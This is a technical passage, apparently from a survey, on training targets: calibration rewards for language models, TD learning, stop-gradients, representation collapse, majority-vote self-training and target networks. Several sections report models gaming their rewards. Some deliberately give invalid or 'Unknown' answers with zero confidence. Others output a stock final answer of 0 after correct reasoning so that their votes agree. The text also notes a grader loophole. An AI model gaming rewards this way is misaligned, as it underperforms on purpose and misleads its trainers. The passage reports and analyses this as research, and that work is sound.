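Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models with a reward for correctness minus the Brier loss. If y is 1 for a correct answer and c is the stated confidence, the reward is y − (c − y)². For an answer that is correct with probability p, the average is

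p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

This is highest at c = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being right. The reward is the same as the share score above.

Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scores work too, if the reward for a correct answer is large enough. At every confidence c, the reward must be at least as large as the loss after a correct answer minus the loss after a wrong one. For the Brier loss, this difference is 1 − 2c, which is never more than 1. For the logarithmic loss, it is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches zero, so no finite reward is enough.

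The table shows the expected reward when the stated confidence is correct:

| Chance of being right | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, an answer that is sure to be wrong gets 0, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right gets −0.19 on average. An attempt does better than a surely wrong answer only if its chance of being right is above about 65%, or above 50% with a double-weight Brier score.

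Damani and colleagues tested the single-weight Brier reward on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one copy of the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs, and another on mathematics. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. The researchers measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy.

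| Test questions | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with Brier | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, with Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

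When Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which maximizes that reward. When they applied the same score only to the words of the analysis and confidence, leaving the reasoning and answer out of the update, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. This works like a stop-gradient, because the score can train the confidence but not the choice of answer. The calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for joint training.

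### Deliberately wrong answers

To test the logarithmic score, Damani and colleagues built a guessing game with five options, unknown probabilities and at most five past draws to learn from. The model could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it did this nearly every time and had an accuracy of zero, while the version trained with the Brier score reached 34.4%. The logarithmic version did not fail this way on HotpotQA, where it scored 59.5%. But those test questions included all the necessary paragraphs, so giving an invalid answer would rarely have earned a better score.

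Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found deliberate wrong answers on ordinary datasets. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, and split HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs by difficulty. These are the accuracies:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
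| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The last two rewards eliminated a larger share of correct answers on harder questions, as expected from the thresholds. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 39–53% to almost zero under both of these rewards but stayed at 38–51% under the single-weight Brier reward. On easy problems from another mathematics set, the logarithmic reward still reached 94%, compared with 95% for correctness-only training.

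Reducing the weight on the logarithmic score to about 0.19 prevented the problem. With that weight, trying harder raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 1 in 203.

Tan and colleagues also extend the theorem to rewards in which the bonus for being correct varies with the stated confidence. Suppose a correct answer earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c), both with continuous derivatives. Honest confidence and best effort never cost the model any reward exactly when three conditions hold:

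- f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are the same function
- that function is never positive
- f is at least as large as g as c approaches zero

Together these say that G is convex with a slope that is never negative, the same condition that Oesterheld and Conitzer found for shares.

The guarantee also depends on which answers the grader accepts. Tan and colleagues don't specify how to grade "not enough information" when the evidence is missing. If a grader always marked that answer correct, the model could give it with full confidence and score 1, which is more than any uncertain attempt at the question would score.

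### When training does not reach the best confidence

The theorems identify the best policy under a reward, but training may not find it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the correctness-plus-Brier reward. Accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 64.2% when trained on correctness alone, and calibration error fell from 0.315 to 0.145 on mathematics and from 0.515 to 0.312 on other subjects. But the model still used only a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence differed by only 9.7%.

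Wang and colleagues trace this to how policy gradients work. The push on each confidence value equals the probability of stating it times the difference between that value's expected reward and the current average. Suppose a model states 0.95 in 99% of its samples for an answer that is right 40% of the time. Switching to 0.4 would raise the expected reward by 0.30, but the total size of the pushes on all the confidence values is at most 0.02 because the model rarely states any other value. Training the model first on examples with a wide range of confidences helped. After reinforcement learning, its errors were 0.086 on mathematics and 0.182 on other subjects.

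*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a clearer failure with a similar reward on Qwen3-14B. Over 437 training steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers tuned these runs only lightly, so better settings might have worked.

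## Must the target be independent of the parameters being trained?

In the last two sections, forecasters could influence an outcome or choose which outcome counted, but the outcome itself was an observation. In TD learning, and in many networks that learn from images or text, the system computes part of the target itself. Designers often describe such a target as "fixed", which can mean any of three things:

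- Its value never depends on the parameters, as the independence condition requires.
- Its value depends on the parameters, but a stop-gradient keeps training from adjusting it directly. Ordinary TD targets are like this.
- Its value comes from an older copy of the network and stays constant for a while, an arrangement that the next section examines.

Accurate learning doesn't require full independence, but a target that depends on the parameters needs something else to tie it to the evidence.

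### One transition, two updates

Suppose an agent moves from state A to state B and receives no reward. There is no discount, so the target for V(A) is simply V(B). The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1. The table shows what one update does from two different starting points:

| Before the update | After a semi-gradient step | After a full-gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| V(A) = 1, V(B) = 0 | V(A) = 0.9, V(B) = 0 | V(A) = 0.9, V(B) = 0.1 |
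| V(A) = 0, V(B) = 1 | V(A) = 0.1, V(B) = 1 | V(A) = 0.1, V(B) = 0.9 |

In the top row, the full gradient also raises V(B), and B looks better only because A was overvalued. In the bottom row, where A was undervalued, the same rule makes B look worse. The full gradient moves the two estimates toward each other, whichever is higher, so the error is predictability bias rather than favourable bias.

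If the agent repeated the update on this one transition, the semi-gradient would move V(A) to V(B), while the full gradient would move both values to one half. If the agent also recorded that B always ends the episode with no reward, both methods would converge to the correct value of 0 for both states, because no other values make every error zero. For the full gradient, this result depends on the outcomes being certain.

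### The A-split example

In a standard example called the A-split, every episode starts in A. Half the time the agent moves to B, which always gives a reward of 1, and half the time it moves to C, which always gives 0. The first move gives no reward, and there is no discount. The true values are therefore ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The learner keeps a separate number for each state, so it could store these values exactly.

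Semi-gradient TD converges to the true values. Gradient descent on the squared TD error, called the naive full gradient, converges to ¾ for B and ¼ for C. To see why, hold V(A) at ½ and take the episodes that pass through B. Their total squared error is

(V(B) − ½)² + (1 − V(B))²

which is smallest halfway between ½ and 1. The same calculation puts C halfway between ½ and 0.

| Values of A, B and C | Squared error on the first move | Squared error on the second move | Average |
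|---|---|---|---|
| ½, 1, 0 (true) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| ½, ¾, ¼ | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The false values have half the loss of the true ones, so more data would only bring the learner closer to them. The errors at B and C also cancel, so averaging them over many episodes would reveal no optimism.

For tins with a 30% success rate, the naive full gradient gives a gripped tin a value of 0.65 and a dropped one 0.15. A robot using these values would put down a gripped tin, whose true value is 1, to start another job worth 0.7. MuZero's loss has the same fault in a stronger form, because it pulls both values all the way to 0.3.

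### Why one sample of the next state is not enough

The average squared TD error at a state has two parts:

(average TD error)² + γ² × variance of V(s′)

The average TD error is called the *Bellman error*, or Bellman residual, and it is zero when the values are correct. At A, the true values have a Bellman error of 0, but the TD error still has a variance of ¼. A full gradient can reduce this variance by making the values of B and C more similar. A semi-gradient cannot, because it treats the values of the next states as constants.

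Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, proposed gradient descent on the squared Bellman error itself to get reliable convergence, since semi-gradient TD can diverge when states share parameters. But the gradient of a squared average is a product of two averages, and using the same sampled next state in both brings the variance back. An unbiased estimate needs two independent next states from the same starting point, which is known as the *double-sampling problem*. From A, the two TD errors would each be +½ or −½ at random, and their product would average zero, as it should. A simulator can return to the same state and sample again, but a real robot can't grip the same tin twice from exactly the same position. The problem disappears when each state and action has only one possible result.

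In *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization*, Kang and Jang (2025) analyse a method that replaces the second sample with a second network. This auxiliary network predicts the next state's value from the current state and action, and the method subtracts γ² times its squared error from the squared TD error. At the true values in the A-split, the auxiliary network predicts ½ with a squared error of ¼, so subtracting γ²/4 cancels the unwanted variance. The method serves the same purpose as Voelcker and colleagues' variance correction, but does not need repeated draws from a model.

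Kang and Jang prove that the excess squared Bellman error shrinks as 1/n for n independent records if the auxiliary network can represent the average next value and the loss has a suitable shape. Several earlier bounds shrank only as 1/√n. With 100 times as much data, the new bound falls by a factor of 100 and the older ones by a factor of 10.

A second sample doesn't help when different states look the same. Suppose half the tins are oily and always slip, half are dry and never do, and they all look identical on camera. The robot's records are then the same as those from the A-split. But each tin now has only one possible result, so a second sample would match the first, and minimising the squared Bellman error again gives ¾ and ¼. Semi-gradient TD still gives 1 and 0. The random world and the oily one produce the same records but have different minimum points, so a learner can't work out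 from any amount of data which minimum to look for. An auxiliary network given only the camera image predicts ½ for every tin, so it removes the same ¼ in both worlds and restores the correct values.

When the agent also chooses its actions, the target contains a maximum over them, and the squared Bellman error has kinks and possibly several local minima. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (Lee and Yang, 2026) proves that a suitable form of gradient descent still approaches points where the loss has no downhill direction. Projected value iteration, a common alternative, may not converge in the same setting. The paper's analysis uses exact averages over next states, so it does not address the double-sampling problem.

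Even an exact gradient may lead to poor behaviour. In *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016) generated random decision problems and computed every gradient from the true dynamics. Searching for a policy with a small Bellman residual worked well only if the training states were close to those the best policy would visit. Searching directly for a high average return worked whichever training states they used. So the stop-gradient in TD learning is a simple way to avoid one specific bias, and methods without it need extra mechanisms to reach the same values.

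### How reward determines a bootstrapped value

A TD target behind a stop-gradient still contains the learner's own estimate. Take a state that always leads back to itself, with a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1. Its value has to satisfy

V = 0 + 1 × V

If a state always leads back to itself, with no reward and no discounting, its value equation is V = V, which any number satisfies. If the network starts with a value of 5, the target is also 5, so the error is zero and neither a semi-gradient nor a full-gradient update changes the value. With a discount factor of 0.9, the equation becomes V = 0.9V, which only 0 satisfies. If every step also gives a reward of 1, the equation becomes V = 1 + 0.9V, which only 10 satisfies.

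The same holds for any number of states. As Geist and colleagues note, when the discount factor γ is below 1, the true value function is the only one that satisfies the Bellman equation for a given policy. To see why, suppose two value functions both satisfy it, and D is the largest gap between them at any state. Each value is a reward plus γ times an average of later values. Subtracting one function from the other cancels the rewards, so the gap at every state is at most γD. D is therefore at most γD, which is possible only if D is zero.

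If there is no discounting, a guaranteed ending can ground the target instead. The A-split has a discount factor of 1, but every episode stops after two moves and nothing comes after the last reward, so each value traces back to a reward.

As the discount factor γ approaches 1, reward constrains the values more weakly. In the zero-reward loop with γ = 0.99, a false value of 1 has a target of 0.99, so its squared Bellman error is only 0.0001. TD learning with a step size of 0.1 removes a thousandth of the remaining error in the value per update and takes about 690 updates to halve it. Lee and Yang prove more generally that the squared Bellman error is at least the squared error in the values times a constant that contains (1 − γ)². This lower bound shrinks as γ approaches 1 and is zero at γ = 1.

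The argument for a single solution also assumes that the equation holds at every state. If a fixed dataset records a move from A to B but nothing that happened after B, then V(A) = γV(B) fits the data for any V(B), so an optimistic initial guess at B can go uncorrected and raise the estimate at A. Lee and Yang cite work by Fujimoto and colleagues showing that, with incomplete data, the Bellman error can shrink while the values stay wrong.

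### Targets that contain no reward

In self-predictive learning, a network turns each state into a list of features, and a smaller network, the *predictor*, guesses the next state's features from the current ones. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with TD learning, where the value function is "grounded in the immediate reward". The target in self-predictive learning includes no reward. If the network gives every state the same features, every prediction is perfect, just as V = V holds for any value of V.

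The clearest demonstration comes from an image recognition paper, *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020), which tested SimSiam with and without its stop-gradient and changed nothing else. When SimSiam's features were used to classify images from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, accuracy was 67.7% with the stop-gradient and 0.1%, the level of chance, without it. The version without it quickly collapsed and reached the lowest possible loss.

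A model with one weight shows how this happens. Each picture has a single property x, with variance 1, and each of its two altered views shows x plus separate noise with variance 0.25. The feature is w times what the view shows. The predictor multiplies the first view's feature by p to guess the second's. If w shrinks to zero, all pictures look the same to the network. With half the squared error as the loss, training changes w at these rates:

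| | Full gradient | Stop-gradient on the target |
|---|---|---|
| No predictor (p = 1) | −0.50w | −0.25w |
| Best predictor (p = 0.8) | −0.45w | 0 |

The full gradient always shrinks w, because smaller features are easier to match. The stop-gradient alone doesn't prevent this. Part of the first view is noise, so the best guess for the second view is 0.8 times the first. Without a predictor, the guess can only get smaller if w shrinks, but that shrinks the target too, so w keeps shrinking. A predictor scales the guess down instead, so w stays the same.

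*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* proves the corresponding result for linear networks with many weights. Removing either the stop-gradient or the predictor drives the weights to zero, under a mild condition on the curvature of the loss. Tang and colleagues prove that, for an idealised agent whose predictor is always optimal, a stop-gradient on the target preserves the features' lengths and the angles between them, so features that start out different never merge. In simulations of 100 random environments, two features began to align when the researchers let the gradient through the target or added noise to the predictor.

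Preventing collapse does not guarantee useful features. Tang and colleagues show that when transitions are equally likely in both directions, training moves the features toward those that carry the most information about what happens next. Without that symmetry, training can make the features less informative. A near-optimal predictor can also reduce accuracy. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* reports about 41% accuracy on a small image dataset when a near-optimal linear predictor was computed and inserted after every batch, compared with 74–75% when gradient descent trained the predictor.

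### Preventing collapse without a stop-gradient

The stop-gradient works by limiting how the features can change. A designer can instead penalize features that are too alike and let the gradient flow everywhere. In the one-weight model with no predictor, the full-gradient loss is 0.25w². Adding ½(w² − 1)² moves the minimum from w = 0 to about w = 0.87 without a stop-gradient.

Liu, Suganuma and Okatani reported in *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles* (2022) that SimSiam's stop-gradient and predictor implicitly push different features to be uncorrelated. When they removed the stop-gradient and imposed that constraint directly, the model performed comparably to the leading methods on ImageNet.

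*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) uses no stop-gradient and no second, slowly updated network. One term of its loss matches the features of different views of the same input, and another, called SIGReg, controls the overall spread of the features. SIGReg projects a batch of features onto random directions and checks whether each set of projections follows a standard bell curve. Identical features would all project to a single point and fail the check. A large LeJEPA model reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, and training stayed stable at 1.8 billion parameters.

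The check can miss a partial collapse. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) searched for batches of 256 feature lists that would pass SIGReg while using only some of the 64 available dimensions. Every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those confined to 32. Checking more directions didn't help detect the collapse, but using larger batches did. The features of trained LeJEPA models also had an effective dimension far below the number available.

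Das and Chaudhari also dispute the goal of a perfect bell curve. The matching term favours smaller features for ambiguous pictures, whose views disagree most, while the bell curve requires a feature list's size to be unrelated to its direction. They replaced SIGReg with a penalty that controls size and direction separately and lets them depend on each other, and final accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.8 percentage points. LeJEPA had already shown that a stop-gradient isn't necessary, since its network learned useful features while the gradient flowed through its targets. The remaining dispute is about which penalty works best.

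### Labels that are fixed and wrong

A target can be independent of the parameters and still be unrelated to what happens in the world. Suppose an engineer labels every tin 0.9 because the robot is supposed to succeed. No change to the network can alter these labels. Training with squared error moves the forecast to 0.9, which implies a gain of 0.4 points per attempt when the robot actually loses 0.2. The loss is proper and the gradient has only a prediction term, so the optimism comes from the labels.

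A system's own guess can also become a fixed label. If an early version of the robot forecasts 0.7 for tins and the designer saves that number to train a new network, the new network will learn to forecast 0.7 and reach a loss of zero. If the designer first rounds the guess to 0 or 1, the new network will learn to forecast 1, or 0 if the early guess was 0.4. Independence prevents the network from changing its labels during training, but it doesn't restrict where the labels come from.

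### Language models trained on their own majority vote

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The most common final answer became the label, and each solution that agreed with it earned a reward of 1. No gradient passed through this vote, but the label still depended on the parameters because the model produced all the answers.

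Training on the model's own votes at first worked about as well as training on true answers. On two of the three training sets, accuracy on separate competition problems reached nearly the same peak. On DAPO, the third and harder set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final accuracy from training on true answers, and then collapsed while the reward from the model's votes jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guaranteed that its votes agreed.

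*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model answering science questions. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for a question about a spinning wheel, then answered 0. Both answers earned full reward because all the other samples also ended in 0.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote among 32 samples picks the wrong answer more than 80% of the time, so training usually rewards it and makes it more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the model's most likely answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is correct.

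That leaves the early improvement unexplained. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute it to the fact that all questions share the same parameters. They found that a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the rest came from other questions in the batch. Wrong labels therefore do little harm if they push the parameters in unrelated directions, because those pushes largely cancel while pushes from correct labels add up.

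Their formula gives the size of the misdirected part of an update relative to the update from true answers. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and each wrong label pushes as hard as a correct one. Using degrees of alignment close to those Wilson and colleagues measured, the misdirected part is:

| Questions per batch | Errors in unrelated directions | Errors in a shared direction |
|---|---|---|
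| 256 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

Larger batches average out unrelated errors but not shared ones. In experiments on real gradients, randomly reversing up to 30% of the true rewards left the direction of the average update unchanged, but that direction was lost when the same fraction was reversed by a common rule, which penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. On five models, the errors from majority voting were about as unrelated to each other as random errors, and the average update pointed the same way as the update from true answers, within measurement error. This match held only for individual steps, and after a full run the model trained on true answers still did better on separate problems.

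Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when many questions share the same error, as with a widespread misconception, or when repeated training on the same questions lets errors build up. Shafayat and colleagues also saw a collapse on their easier training set, after more than two passes through it. Giving one stock answer to every question is an extreme case of a shared error.

Using the original model's votes as fixed labels would make the labels independent of later training. A stock answer would then earn no reward on most questions, but votes that were wrong at the start would stay wrong. Shafayat and colleagues instead suggest stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when accuracy peaks. The known answers don't train the model, but they provide evidence independent of its votes.

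## What do target networks add?

Under semi-gradient updates, a bootstrapped target still moves whenever the network changes. A target network delays that movement.

### A frozen copy

The method comes from the deep Q-network, or DQN, an agent that learned to play Atari games from screen images. It uses *Q-learning*, in which the target for an action is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Training repeats four steps:

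1. Copy the live network's parameters θ into a second network, with parameters θ⁻.
2. Draw recorded moves from a replay buffer and compute each target with the copy, as r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻).
3. Move the live network's predictions toward these targets, leaving θ⁻ alone.
4. After K updates, overwrite θ⁻ with θ and start again.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the target network and the replay buffer as two important ingredients of DQN. Many later agents refresh the copy by slow averaging instead. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula, which applies after every update:

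θ⁻ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ⁻

With τ = 0.01, the copy closes 1% of its gap to the live network each time.

Mikulik and Hessel's two-state example shows what the copy changes. With the same step size as before, 0.05, the first two semi-gradient updates are:

| Updates | Prediction, no copy | Target, no copy | Prediction, frozen copy | Target, frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 1.10 | −0.10 | 1.10 |
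| 1 | 0.62 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.96 | 0.91 | 1.10 |

The first update is the same with or without a target network, because the copy and the live network still match. After that, the target stays fixed until the copy is refreshed. If training holds the copy until the prediction reaches 1.10, the next refresh raises the target to 1.90, and repeated refreshes bring both the prediction and the target to 3.50. Training without a copy on the same transition also ends at 3.50.

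For linear models, Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Target Networks*, write the target-network update as the ordinary semi-gradient update plus a correction for how far the next state's value has moved since the last refresh. In the second update above, that movement is 0.48, so the correction reduces the error from 0.96 to 0.48. The correction contains no derivative of the target. A program that used the copy without a stop-gradient would compute the same update, because the copied parameters θ⁻ are separate from the ones being trained. Using a copy therefore changes the timing of the target's movement, but the gradient still comes only from the prediction term.

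In 2015, DQN's designers at DeepMind tested the agent with and without the target network on five Atari games. With the replay buffer in place, removing the target network lowered the best score on all five, from 1,006 to 831 on Enduro and from 2,894 to 823 on Seaquest. The test measured game scores, so it provides evidence about learning performance but little evidence about whether the predicted values were too high or too low.

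### When freezing the target prevents divergence

Suppose state A always leads to state B, and B always leads back to itself. There is no reward, so both true values are 0. The network has two parameters, u and v, with V(A) = u and V(B) = 2u + v, so it can represent any pair of values. The discount factor is 0.9. The training data is split evenly between the two states, although an agent would spend nearly all its time in B.

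When B's estimate is positive and A's is lower, training raises u to bring A's estimate up toward 0.9V(B). The same change raises V(B) by twice as much. Data from B corrects the error only weakly, because B's target is 90% of B's own estimate. With a step size of 0.1 and averaged updates, the estimates swing between positive and negative, and the swings double in size about every 92 updates.

If training holds a copy fixed until the live network fits the targets computed from it, both new values equal 0.9 times the copy's V(B), so the error shrinks by 10% at each refresh. The estimates still diverge if the copy lasts only nine updates, but converge if it lasts ten.

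Bootstrapping, parameters shared between states, and data from a different policy than the one being evaluated can together cause this failure, and researchers call the combination the *deadly triad*. In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) tested a standard example that Baird designed to make TD learning diverge. With a step size of 0.01, the estimates diverged when the target network stayed fixed for 1, 5 or 10 updates and converged when it stayed fixed for 500 or more.

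Their theory treats each refresh period as a mixture of one ordinary TD step and a complete fit to the frozen target. Longer periods put more weight on the complete fit. Fellows and colleagues prove that a long enough period makes learning stable under these main conditions:

- repeated complete fits would themselves converge
- the loss against a frozen target curves upward in every direction
- the step size is constant and small enough for that curvature
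- the samples are independent, and the updates are smooth with limited noise

The expected error then shrinks geometrically to a level set by the noise, and a smaller step size lowers that level. Adding a penalty that is zero whenever the target network and the live network agree can ensure that the first condition holds without changing the solution.

Many convergence proofs use step sizes that shrink to zero instead of staying constant. Fellows and colleagues show that a fixed refresh period then gives no extra stability. In the two-state example, cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the necessary period from 10 updates to about 90, so any fixed period eventually becomes too short as the step size shrinks.

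### Growth despite a frozen copy

In both Baird's example and the two-state one, the network can represent every possible set of values. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, 2022) describes a case where the network can't, and where a target network fails.

There are two states and two actions. The first action always leads to state 1 and the second to state 2. From state 1 the actions earn 1 and 2 points, and from state 2 they earn 2 and 4. The model has one parameter, θ, and values these four choices at θ, 2θ, 2θ and 4θ. The data contain both actions equally often. If the live model fits each frozen target completely, a positive θ becomes

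1 + 1.2γθ

at the next refresh. When γ is above 5/6, the multiplier exceeds 1 and θ grows without limit.

With γ = 0.9 and θ starting at 0, the best choice, taking the second action in state 2, has a true value of 40. Its estimate passes 40 at the eighth refresh and reaches about 2,300 by the fiftieth. The estimate becomes too favourable even though the rewards are correct and no gradient passes through the target. The model is too simple to fit all four values, so it makes an error, and each refresh puts that error into the next targets.

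Chen, Clarke and Maguluri stop the growth by truncating the copy's values at the largest possible return, which is 1/(1 − γ) for rewards between 0 and 1, and 40 here. With that cap, θ settles at about 12.3:

| Choice | Estimate after truncation | True value |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, first action | 12 | 35 |
| State 1, second action | 25 | 38 |
| State 2, first action | 25 | 36 |
| State 2, second action | 40 | 40 |

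The agent now chooses the best action in both states, but three of its four estimates are far too low. The general theorem doesn't guarantee accurate estimates either. It covers linear models and requires data in which every state and action keeps appearing, a small constant step size, and a long enough refresh period. Under those conditions the expected error stays bounded, but the bound includes the model's worst fitting error divided by 1 − γ, which is ten times that error when γ = 0.9.

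A target network can even cause divergence. Suppose a one-parameter model gives a state the value w and its successor −2w, with no reward and γ = 0.9, and the data contain only this transition. Ordinary TD learning with a step size of 0.1 shrinks w by 28% per update. If a frozen copy supplies the target instead, and is refreshed only once the live model fits that target, w goes from 1 to −1.8, then to 3.24, and keeps growing in magnitude. Piché and colleagues propose computing the target from the current model, with a stop-gradient, and adding a penalty when a prediction moves far from an older copy's prediction for the same state. They prove that, for models with one feature and long refresh periods, this method converges wherever a target network does.

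### Learning without a copy

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) removes both the target network and the large replay buffer from deep Q-learning. Its agent, PQN, plays many copies of a game in parallel and learns from the fresh experience. For stability, it relies on *layer normalisation*, which rescales a layer's outputs for each input separately to keep their overall size within a fixed limit.

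The two-state example shows why this might help. B's features, (2, 1), are longer than A's, (1, 0), so correcting A moves B a lot. If B's features shrink to the same length as A's, the ordinary semi-gradient update converges without a copy.

Gallici and colleagues prove that layer normalisation and a penalty on large weights together make TD learning converge, even with a nonlinear network and data from another policy. The normalised layer has to be wide enough, and the proof assumes bounded parameters, smooth activation functions and step sizes that shrink to zero. Learning converges to a point where the average update is zero, but the values at that point may still be wrong. A strong weight penalty also pulls estimates toward zero, so the researchers recommend using it sparingly.

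Layer normalisation and the weight penalty together prevented divergence on Baird's example, with layer normalisation contributing most of the effect. Outside that example, PQN needed no weight penalty. It matched the median Atari score of Rainbow, a much more elaborate descendant of DQN, in about a fiftieth of the training time. It reached human level in 40 of the 57 games. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, it scored 16.0% of the maximum, compared with 15.3% for PPO, a standard policy-gradient method.

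These results show that a competitive agent doesn't need a target network, but not that layer normalisation alone replaces it, because PQN also uses targets that combine several steps of real reward before using the network's own estimates. In a test on ten Atari games, these targets did much better than one-step targets.

### How long to keep the copy

Target networks nevertheless remain "the de facto standard in value-based RL", according to Pleiss and colleagues. Practitioners have to choose how often to refresh them, since refreshing too often makes the targets move too much and refreshing too rarely leaves them out of date.

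*The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off for agents that store a separate number for each state and action. Each refresh period shrinks the old error by a factor of γ and adds new error from fitting noisy samples. Early in training the old error is large, so a short, rough fit is enough. Later the new error dominates, and only a longer fit can reduce it.

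They prove that periods should therefore grow geometrically. With γ = 0.9, each would be about 7% longer than the last. Even the best constant period needs more data than growing periods do, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that each action in each state has at least some minimum chance of being tried at every step. In a small grid world, learning stopped improving early with short constant periods and was slow with long ones, while growing periods avoided both problems.

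Pleiss and colleagues keep the refresh schedule but change which data the agent learns from. On four small Atari-like games, the live network was closer to the next copy than the current copy was in 97.8% of the snapshots they took, so they use the live network as an estimate of the next copy. Their method draws twice as many recorded moves as it needs, compares the updates that the two networks' targets imply for each move, and trains on the half where those updates agree most. On ten Atari games, the median gain in peak score was 38%, and training took about 3% longer.

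This selection could make the targets less grounded. Suppose the value of the next state has risen by 0.1 since the last refresh. After a lucky reward, the live network's target is 0.7 above the current prediction and the copy's is 0.6 above, so the agreement score is 1, the maximum. After an unlucky reward, the targets are 0.3 and 0.4 below, and the score is 0.75. The method would therefore favour lucky outcomes while values are rising and unlucky ones while they are falling. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that selecting by agreement biases the updates, but accept this to get fresher targets. They measured scores, so the size of any resulting bias in the values is unknown.

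### Training the target

A moving target that learns from the predictions doesn't have to be self-serving. *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2025) introduces a method that works with such a target. The method never copies parameters from the live network to the target network. It uses gradient descent to train the target network to match the live network's prediction for the same state and action, while the live network learns from targets that the target network supplies. Each update treats the other network's output as a constant.

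Lee and colleagues prove that when the estimates are stored in tables, both sets converge to the correct values for any positive weight on the matching loss. The proof assumes independent samples and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. Once the estimates stop changing, the two tables must be equal, and the live table must also satisfy the Bellman equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1.

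In the A-split, a full gradient left the value of B at ¾. Under gradient tracking, the target network's value for B follows the live network's, which the observed reward pulls to 1. Learning changes the targets in both cases, but only the full gradient changes B's value to make A's outcome easier to predict.

In a second version, each network learns from the other's targets and also moves toward the other's predictions, with weight β. This version also converges to the correct values. When both networks have stopped changing, subtracting one's equation from the other's shows that the largest gap between them, multiplied by 1 + 2β, is at most γ times that same gap, so the gap must be zero.

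Deep versions of both methods performed about as well as DQN on simple control tasks and were slightly less sensitive to their settings. They often learned faster at first but then collapsed, which Lee and colleagues attribute to target updates that overshoot. So a trainable target can be grounded and still be unstable in a large network.

### A reward bonus behind a frozen copy

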